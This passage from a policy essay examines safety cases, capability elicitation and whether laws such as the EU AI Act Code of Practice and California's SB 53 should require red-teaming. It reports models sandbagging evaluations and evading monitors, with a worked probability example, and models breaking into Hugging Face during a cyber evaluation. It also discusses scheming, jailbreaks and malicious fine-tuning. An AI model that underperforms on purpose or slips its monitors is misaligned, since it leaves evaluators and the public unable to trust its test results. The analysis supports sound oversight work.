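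| The hacking puzzles and pass marks are good stand-ins for the real task | Expert opinion and experiments with people | Evaluators who pick tasks the model does badly, or skills that add up to more than their separate scores |
| The model scores below the pass marks, both when it helps a person and when it works as an agent | Test results and independent review | Mistakes in running the test or interpreting the results |
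| Evaluators brought out as much ability as the threat requires (the elicitation assumption) | Records, transcripts, audits and fine-tuning | Secret techniques, better training data or sandbagging |

Goemans and colleagues split the elicitation assumption into the claim that the evaluators tried hard enough and the claim that the model wasn't sandbagging. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but a sophisticated one requires evaluators to use tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, with a stopping rule like METR's. Even then, a state might elicit more capability than the evaluators did by training the model on a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds to allow for this.

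In 2024 they thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but a developer can't rely on that now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting this. This finding comes mainly from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it concerns Astra's capabilities rather than its tendencies.

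The template's method for choosing threats has a weakness. Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the easiest ones, because a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a high concern elsewhere. This works if anything that would help an expert would also help a novice. But a model that supplies only the one step an expert lacks could fail to help novices in a test and still be dangerous when an expert uses it. A safety case about non-experts therefore needs separate evidence to cover anyone else.

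The claims in the template are also either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions assign them probabilities. Suppose a case needs eight independent claims to be true. If the developer is 99% sure of seven but only 80% sure of the elicitation assumption, the probability that all eight are true is about 75%. Making the other seven certain would raise this only to 80%. Better threat research or more independent review would therefore barely help, but another month of elicitation might help more.

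### How far inability arguments have given way

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, but thought it "unlikely to be the main focus" in the long run, because models would eventually cross the thresholds. They worried that the alternatives had no well-established methods and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed them.

At the leading companies, this has largely happened for known biological weapons and for cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" capability in cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as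 High in both fields.

OpenAI still made an inability argument about the next cyber threshold. On 9 July, it said GPT-5.6 was not "Critical" because the models could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on their own. Eight weeks later, on 3 September, it released its next flagship, Astra, which had reached Critical. The argument about GPT-5.6 may still be correct, because Astra is a different model, but it would have been wrong to extend it to Astra.

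Developers still use inability arguments for the higher thresholds and for AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in that family below High for AI self-improvement. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was well below the company's human researchers and engineers. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below the higher weapons threshold. A safety case for one model can therefore rely on safeguards for the threshold the model has crossed and on inability for the one above.

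Sometimes a developer can't make either claim. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models were reaching the top of the test's range and the people they tried to influence were simulated. A developer in this position can build a harder test or assume that the model has the capability, but can't use the result to argue that the model lacks it.

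Developers have also made inability arguments about models that might act against them. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own objectives. To do so, it would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

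In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly at the abilities DeepMind's tests measured. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. They also questioned whether severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Ordinary checks failed to catch the fault even though nobody was hiding it. The accident doesn't prove that deliberate sabotage would succeed as easily, but it weakens the claim that causing such damage requires great skill at concealment.

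Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness also makes a product more useful, so DeepMind is working to create an ability that the safety case requires the model to lack. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), other researchers include an inability argument in a worked safety case but note that future versions would probably drop it.

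### What each kind of test supports

The table gives the strongest claim a developer can make after each testing choice, assuming the tests went well and the model did not reach the danger level. The periods are rough, because they depend on how quickly other people's methods improve.

| Testing choice | Strongest claim | Adversary covered | How long the claim lasts | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
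| Released model, plain prompts | People who simply ask don't get dangerous help | Casual users | Until the product changes or someone publishes a jailbreak | A jailbreak, or just a better question |
| Released model, expert prompting | People who prompt no better than the testers don't get dangerous help | Novices and some professionals who use the public product | Weeks or months, until better prompts spread | A public or purchased jailbreak, or access to fine-tuning |
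| Helpful-only model with tools | Defeating the safeguards would not make the model dangerous | Anyone limited to prompts and scaffolds no better than the evaluators' | Until the next scheduled test, if the safety margin is large enough | A better scaffold, a larger token budget, stolen weights or sandbagging |
| Task-specific training | The model lacks the ability, even if it had been holding back | The people above, customers of a fine-tuning service, and a model that might sandbag | Until the next scheduled test or a major change to the model | Poor examples, or sandbagging on tasks unlike those in the training |
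| Malicious fine-tuning | Someone with the weights could not make the model dangerous | Groups with no more skill, data or computing power than the evaluators | Until the next test if the model is hosted; it has to last for years if the weights are public | Better data or training methods, or groups that build on each other's work |
| Red-teamed safeguards | The model may be dangerous, but attackers are unlikely to get enough help through the product | Attackers who use the product and are no better than the red team | As long as monitoring and repair work, and until the safeguards change | A secret universal jailbreak, slow repairs or stolen weights |

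Tests of the released model can't support an inability argument, because refusals can hide ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example argument that pairs the claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" with evidence that training makes it refuse. This evidence supports a claim only about the unmodified system.

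Task-specific training and malicious fine-tuning both change the model's weights. Task-specific training on a few good examples may reveal a hidden ability, but an attacker with the weights can also teach the model something new. Evaluators who want to cover that attacker through malicious fine-tuning need much more data and computing power.

Red-teaming the safeguards can support a release that none of the other tests would justify, but only while the developer keeps monitoring the safeguards. If Anthropic stopped watching for jailbreaks in Fable 5.2, the argument for offering it to everyone would weaken even if the model stayed the same. An inability argument for a hosted model has to be revisited only when elicitation methods improve, the model changes or the next test is due.

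### When the case depends on secure weights

If a safety case relies on evaluators having access that attackers lack, it also relies on the weights staying secure, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. If attackers stole the weights, evaluators would differ from them only in skill, data and money.

Secure weights are an explicit premise of control arguments, and Clymer and colleagues list them as a prerequisite. Inability arguments can also depend on secure weights, even though the system is supposed to be harmless if someone publishes them. This happens if the evaluators did less than a thief could do, for example if they tested a helpful-only model without fine-tuning it on the dangerous task. It also happens if the developer plans to watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model, because nobody can withdraw a stolen copy.

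This can make the reasoning circular. Suppose a developer reserves its strongest security for models above a capability threshold. Its evaluators test a new model using prompts and tools, find that it is below the threshold, and recommend ordinary security. A criminal group then steals the model and fine-tunes it until it is dangerous. The developer relied on the low score to justify ordinary security, but the score was a good guide to the model's danger only if that security prevented theft.

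The developer can avoid the circle by testing the model as a thief would, or by protecting the weights as if the model were dangerous, whatever the tests show. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took the first approach in principle by telling researchers to assume that attackers might steal the weights. A developer can realistically match the methods of criminal groups but not those of leading states, so against states it can rely only on security. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that experts believed determined states could steal frontier weights. Unless a developer can show that its security is now much better, an inability argument that relies on private access should explicitly exclude states.

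### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and let outside experts review the justifications. They list three assumptions behind evaluations of an existing model: the evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm, the proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous ones, and the elicitation was adequate. They list seven more for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them.

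If a developer can't justify its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart would let it report what happened in the tests but not infer that the model is safe. For high-risk systems, they would also stop development. This rule is severe because they think nobody knows how to justify the elicitation assumption for a model that might act on its own. Someone who considers that risk small will find a halt disproportionate, but Barnett and Thiergart want the developer to bear the burden of proof. Both sides can use a list of assumptions to see which attackers and kinds of failure the safety case leaves out.

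Anthropic partly does this in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The report divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including one that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, and lists four ways the assessment might be wrong. Reviewers can therefore dispute a particular claim without first reconstructing the argument.

Barrett and colleagues had to do more of this work themselves when they reviewed the Gemini case. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and scaffold.

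Their review took six people about one day a week for three months, which is longer than the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and Astra. The same people working full time could have done it in about three weeks, but that would cover only one round of criticism, with no reply from the developer. Outside review can probably keep pace with releases only if it starts before the model is finished.

Even when a safety case is fully stated, it is unclear how far anyone can rely on capability assessments for decisions about risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this among its unsolved questions.

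### What sixty failures show

Suppose evaluators give a helpful-only model a command line, a public scaffold and 50 million tokens per attempt. They ask it to break into a simulated company network, and it fails in all of 60 independent attempts. If its true chance of success per attempt is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

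When all *n* attempts fail, a common shortcut puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 attempts. The evaluators can then say with 95% confidence that this model, with this setup, succeeds in no more than about 5% of attempts on networks like the one they tested. The restriction to similar networks matters because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, such predictions hold for tasks drawn from the same set, and real targets aren't drawn from a test set. Evaluators also learn less about other targets by repeating one task 60 times than by trying 60 different tasks.

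Even if each attempt has at most a 5% chance of success, an attacker who can try repeatedly may have a much higher total chance. At 4.9% per attempt, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker's total chance is at most 5%, evaluators need about 58 failed test runs for every attempt the attacker can make. Sixty failures are therefore just enough for an attacker who gets one attempt. For an attacker who gets 100, evaluators would need about 5,800 failures, which would cost around $58,000 at the $10 per run that AISI paid on average in its cyber tests.

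If the threat model includes a criminal group with a full-time specialist who builds a better scaffold, the calculation doesn't limit the group's success rate, because the 60 attempts used a different setup. A better scaffold can raise success many times over, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. The developer has to either narrow its claim to attackers whose methods are no better than the evaluators', or hire specialists and test again. If the specialists divide another 60 attempts equally among six scaffolds and the model always fails, the limit for each scaffold is about 26%. They could get a lower limit by testing fewer scaffolds, but to get one for all six they would need more attempts.

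If the weights leak, the group can also fine-tune the model and run it without supervision. Suppose the evaluators prepared for this by fine-tuning the model for malicious use, and it then failed another 60 times. They can again claim that the chance of success is at most 5% per attempt, provided the thieves fine-tune the model no better than they did. But a group with $1 million could pay for 100,000 attempts at $10 each. Showing that its total chance of success is below 5% would take about 5.8 million failures, so more testing would no longer be practical.

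The developer could still argue that the group can't make 100,000 attempts on a live network without setting off alarms. This is reasonable for the final break-in, but the group may be able to practise unnoticed on its own copy of the target's software. So after a leak, 60 failures support a claim about an attacker who has to succeed at the first try, but almost no claim about one who can practise first.

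Sandbagging causes a different problem, because a model that fails on purpose can fail every attempt. Suppose that, before the test, the evaluators think there is a 70% chance that the model lacks the ability, a 20% chance that it has the ability and would succeed in a fifth of attempts, and a 10% chance that it has the ability and would deliberately fail. The model then fails all 60 attempts. A model that succeeds a fifth of the time would do this less than twice in a million tests, so the evaluators can dismiss that possibility. Sixty failures are equally likely under the other two. The chance that the model lacks the ability rises to 87.5%, and the chance that it is sandbagging also rises, from 10% to 12.5%.

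Another 6,000 failures wouldn't change either figure. The evaluators can claim that the model doesn't show the ability when prompted, but to claim that it lacks the ability, they must accept a one-in-eight chance of being wrong. They expect that training the model on good examples of the task would expose sandbagging nine times out of ten. If the model still fails after that training, the chance that it is sandbagging falls to about 1.4%. If nobody can produce good examples, the chance stays at 12.5%.

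## Should policies and laws make red-teaming compulsory?

A developer usually decides which tests to run for its own safety case, and whether anyone attacks the safeguards. Governments can limit this choice. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act does not specify how hard the testers must try, or whether they must attack safeguards or only look for dangerous abilities.

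### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of the missing detail. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the Act, though the Code says that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

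Signatories write scenarios for each serious risk they identify. They must always consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Before release, they run a full set of evaluations under the Code's Appendix 3. The appendix requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of missing an ability or being fooled by a sandbagging model. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also test the model with tools and scaffolds similar to those it will probably have when people use it.

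The duty to match hostile users therefore applies only if the scenario includes them. If a model escapes control on its own, there may be no attacker to match, but evaluators still have to use state-of-the-art methods and match ordinary use.

Signatories write the scenarios themselves, and the Code doesn't specify how much skill, time or money the misuse actors should have. One developer might describe a lone professional, and another a criminal group. With the working hours assumed earlier, the second developer would have to match about 43 times as much effort as the first, yet both could say they had matched the relevant actor. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods limits this freedom, but it doesn't specify how long evaluators should spend using them.

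Appendix 3.3 of the Commission's Code requires evaluators to test safeguards "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The testing must be broader and deeper the more the decision to accept the risk relies on the safeguards. A developer that relies on its filters has to let people attack them thoroughly, while one with a sound inability argument may need to do very little. The Code's general list of evaluation methods includes red-teaming only as an example, alongside question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people.

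Under the Code, testers also need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most risks with most methods.

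Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. A signatory may go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Relief for models that resemble safe ones

The Commission's Code lifts some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To show that a model qualifies, the developer compares it with a reference model, one risk at a time. The new model must not introduce materially different risk scenarios or score higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences, for example in its tools or safeguards, that would make it materially more dangerous.

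| Duty | Does the relief lift it? |
|---|---|
| State-of-the-art elicitation | No |
| Testing safeguards under attack | No |
| Evaluation by outsiders before release | Yes |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes |
| An updated report every six months | Yes, if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Publishing a summary of the report | Yes |

It makes sense to keep the elicitation duty, because the comparison would be worthless if poor elicitation had lowered the new model's scores. The duty to test safeguards also has to stay, because the reference model may itself depend on safeguards to be safe. A reference model can be one released before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections as a precaution. If a new model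 resembles one like that, its safety also depends on safeguards, and an attack on the old model's safeguards is weak evidence about the new model's.

The relief could let risk build up gradually. Once a model has completed the full assessment and the regulator has its report, that model can become the reference for the next one. The criteria don't clearly prevent a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, from avoiding outside evaluation. Signatories do have to include a wide safety margin in the comparison, and measuring it from the last model that outsiders tested would help.

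### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on making developers publish information. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, a large developer must publish a framework for its approach to safety and send summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer's reports on new models must give the results of these assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

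These duties don't set a standard for elicitation or require a developer to attack its safeguards. A company that used no outside testers could apparently comply by disclosing that fact. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and calls its approach "very light-touch".

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. It also asks whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk. Disclosure can embarrass a company that tests badly only if outsiders can recognise bad testing from a summary. To judge a report that a model failed 60 attempts at a cyberattack, they need to know the token budget, the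 scaffold and whether the model refused.

### What companies require of themselves

Like the European code, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents described earlier make the effort depend on the threat, but each company judges for itself whether it has done enough.

Anthropic's policy has moved furthest from fixed requirements. The first version, from 2023, specified the evaluations in advance, used 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer below the danger level. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped these details in October 2024 because new research could make a specific method outdated. The company instead required evaluators to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries.

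The 1% rule would also have been a poor guide to what attackers can do. If it meant 1% of training compute, OpenAI's gpt-oss would have received about 21,000 chip-hours of elicitation, worth $42,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A model that cost half as much to train would have received half as much elicitation, even though an attacker might spend the same amount on either.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It also included the elicitation and red-teaming criteria described in earlier sections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

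Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry in the policy. The "strong argument" for safety is one of the recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It stopped listing controls for future capability levels because it found such lists "overly rigid". Its own plan still includes red-teaming and bug bounties for the filters against chemical and biological weapons, though Anthropic notes that the specifics may change. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on 2 December 2026.

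The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a flexible policy, which Anthropic can change at any time, relies mainly on trust. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

| Rule | Force | Elicitation | Attacks on safeguards | Outsiders |
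|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary guide to a binding law | State of the art, and at least equal to relevant attackers and ordinary use | As thorough as the decision's reliance on safeguards requires | Must evaluate the model, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer reports its own assessments | No set standard | The developer discloses how far they took part |
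| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Company policy until February 2026 | Findings must extrapolate to realistic attackers | Compulsory for generally accessible systems under the ASL-3 standard | Give input on the assessments |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Current company policy | No set method | Part of the company's plan | Must review heavily redacted risk reports on models that pass the threshold for automated AI research |

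### The incentive to test weakly

The best reason for a legal requirement is that the developer bears most of the cost of a high score, but most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on outsiders. Suppose another month of elicitation costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of showing that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it would cost the company $100 million in delays and extra safeguards, the month's expected cost is $22 million. The company gets some protection from lawsuits and scandal, but much of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk.

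Companies don't always give in to this incentive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as dangerous before they had proof, and Anthropic has disclosed lapses in its own tests. Besides leaving out the techniques mentioned earlier, it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer its policy then required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It may have been right, but the public had to rely on the company both to report the lapses and to assess how serious they were.

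A law that only ordered companies to red-team wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer could comply by hiring inexperienced testers for an afternoon. The European rules on expertise, time and access therefore matter more than the word "adversarial" in the Act. Outside evaluators also help, though less if they depend on the developer for future work. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, and says reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for revenue and reputation.

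### Comparing developers and finding surprises

Common rules would make results easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) assessed eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, against Appendix 3.2 of the European code. It records, for example, whether evaluators varied the token budget in cyber tests. Its summary of the appendix mentions a duty to match "potential misuse actors" but omits the condition that those actors be relevant to the scenario. Developers with different scenarios could therefore appear to have failed the same test.

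If the law specified the tests, they would soon be out of date. In AISI's cyber tests, a token budget that was generous in 2024 would have hidden much of what the newest models can do. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying what developers must report and letting the methods change. The Commission's Code largely does this. Signatories must tell the regulator how they elicited the model's abilities, what access the testers had, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the fully elicited model.

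They must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If accidental refusals spoiled 20% of the runs, five samples would include at least one such run about 67% of the time. If they spoiled only 5%, the chance would be about 23%. Five samples can catch careless work but will probably miss a rare problem, so the regulator's power to ask for more is useful.

Another reason to require attacks is that they can find weaknesses nobody knew about. Some of the universal jailbreaks that AISI found were new, so replaying known attacks wouldn't have revealed them. This is a strong argument for compulsory attacks on safeguards that a developer relies on. It is much weaker for a model that can't do harm even without safeguards, where the concern is a capability that nobody has noticed. To find such capabilities, the Code requires open-ended testing that looks for unexpected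 behaviour and the limits of what a model can do. Evaluators will usually learn more about these from a helpful-only model than from attacking the finished product.

### What compulsory attacks would cost

Skilled testers are cheap for a frontier developer. At the $520 an hour that Anthropic calculated for its bounty, the 74 hours Trajectory Labs spent attacking Fable 5.1 would cost about $38,500, and even 1,000 hours would cost $520,000.

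Finding time for evaluation is harder. GPT-5.6 and Astra were released eight weeks (40 business days) apart. Twenty business days of evaluation would take up half of that time if the developer waited for one release before starting work on the next. Developers can overlap the work by testing near-final versions, but they must then check whether later changes affected the result. A rigid timetable can also make the tests worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval.

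Automation may ease the pressure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. In October 2026, the company announced that it had met the goal nearly three months early, based on a comparison of its automated system with the bounties it ran from April to September on its biological weapons filters. A system like this could attack every new version within days. But the company judged its own success, and only for one subject, so a law shouldn't yet accept automated attacks in place of outside experts.

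A better objection to a blanket requirement is that attacking the safeguards of a model that is harmless without them takes testers away from more dangerous models. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year, only two of which rely on safeguards, and can hire good testers for 1,000 hours. If the law requires equal testing, each model gets 100 hours, enough for two attempts of 50 hours. If the eight weaker models get a ten-hour check each, 460 hours remain for each of the other two, enough for nine attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding one in each of those two models rises from 51% to 96%.

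But somebody has to establish that the eight models really are weak, and a developer can understate a model's ability by testing it badly. The European combination works well here because a developer that wants to avoid a long campaign against its safeguards has to claim that its model lacks the dangerous capability, and needs state-of-the-art elicitation to support that claim. If the elicitation isn't good enough, the developer has to rely on its safeguards and let people attack them. If a law imposed only one of these duties, developers could easily get around it.

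### Dangerous by-products and false reassurance

Compulsory testing would produce more working jailbreaks, more harmful answers and more copies of models with their refusals removed, and thieves might want any of these. Elicitation is also hazardous. In July 2026, models broke into Hugging Face while taking one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. A requirement to test harder could cause some of the accidents it is meant to prevent, unless it also requires secure places to test.

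The Commission's Code covers part of this. Outside evaluators must have suitable information security, and developers must protect models when they give testers deeper access. Evaluators who study a model after release can publish their findings. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, but can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The Code also lists proxy evaluations for classified material among its methods. These precautions are sensible, but a small developer may be unable to contain the most dangerous tests. A government institute with secure facilities could run those instead.

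A legal requirement can also make people too confident. Customers may treat a compulsory test as a certificate of safety, although a failed attack proves little by itself. If a developer only has to show that an attack took place, it has little reason to pay for a better one.

This is an argument for changing what developers must prove by law. The Code requires them to justify the claim that a risk is acceptable, explain their safety margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A developer that released a model after a week of unsuccessful attacks would have to consider what happens if someone finds a universal jailbreak in the second week. Developers would find this requirement harder to treat as a formality, provided the regulator has staff who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

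### Can weak tests come first?

A less demanding rule would let developers use quick tests on weaker models and save the expensive ones for later. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has reviewed AI companies' evaluations, thinks weak elicitation is acceptable if developers will be running the full tests properly by the time models have dangerous capabilities. This is reasonable in principle, because an early test is meant to warn the developer in time, and an imprecise warning can do that.

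The difficulty is knowing when to switch. Let *T* be the danger level, *e* the most that weak elicitation might miss, and *j* the most that the next model might gain. If the current model has a weak score *w*, its successor could reach *w* + *e* + *j*. Full testing can wait for the successor's successor only if this sum is below *T*, so a developer should start on the next model once

*w* ≥ *T* − *e* − *j*.

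With a danger level of 60, a possible miss of 15 and a possible gain of 10, the switch comes at 35 points. But OpenAI's models gained 49 points on a set of hacking puzzles between August and November 2025. With a gain that large, the switch would come at −4, so no score could be low enough to justify waiting. Sandbagging makes the calculation harder, since nobody knows how large *e* might be for a model that fails on purpose.

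Stein-Perlman's approach is therefore safest in fields where ability grows slowly and a quick test has a known error. The Commission's Code accepts it only in part. During development, signatories can run lighter evaluations that don't meet Appendix 3 standards, at points they choose by time, training compute or some other measure. They must complete the full assessment before release. An introductory clause allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk, which is hard to do for a new frontier model. Weaker models are mostly outside these rules because the safety chapter covers only general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

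### Voluntary promises and binding rules

Competition makes it difficult for company policies to replace a law. In explaining its 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a reason for companies to avoid promising too much on their own and for governments to apply the same minimum to everyone. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay its most capable models until its own protections match theirs. Such evidence is hard to get without common tests or outside auditors.

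In the United States, the main national commitments are still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. An audit can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but those procedures may require little elicitation and no red-teaming.

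*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, goes further. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in AI companies, and would limit the speed of AI development. Anthropic might find such rules easier to meet than its smaller rivals would, so lawmakers have reason to examine the details. The incentive problem would still exist even if Amodei's motives were purely commercial.

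Congress may take up the question soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, even if the White House is unenthusiastic. A federal version of SB 53 would make testing more visible but no more thorough. If Congress wants to require thorough testing, it could improve on the European code by having a public body define the attackers that evaluators must match, including their budgets, skills and access. Developers would then have less freedom to make their tests easier by assuming a weaker attacker.
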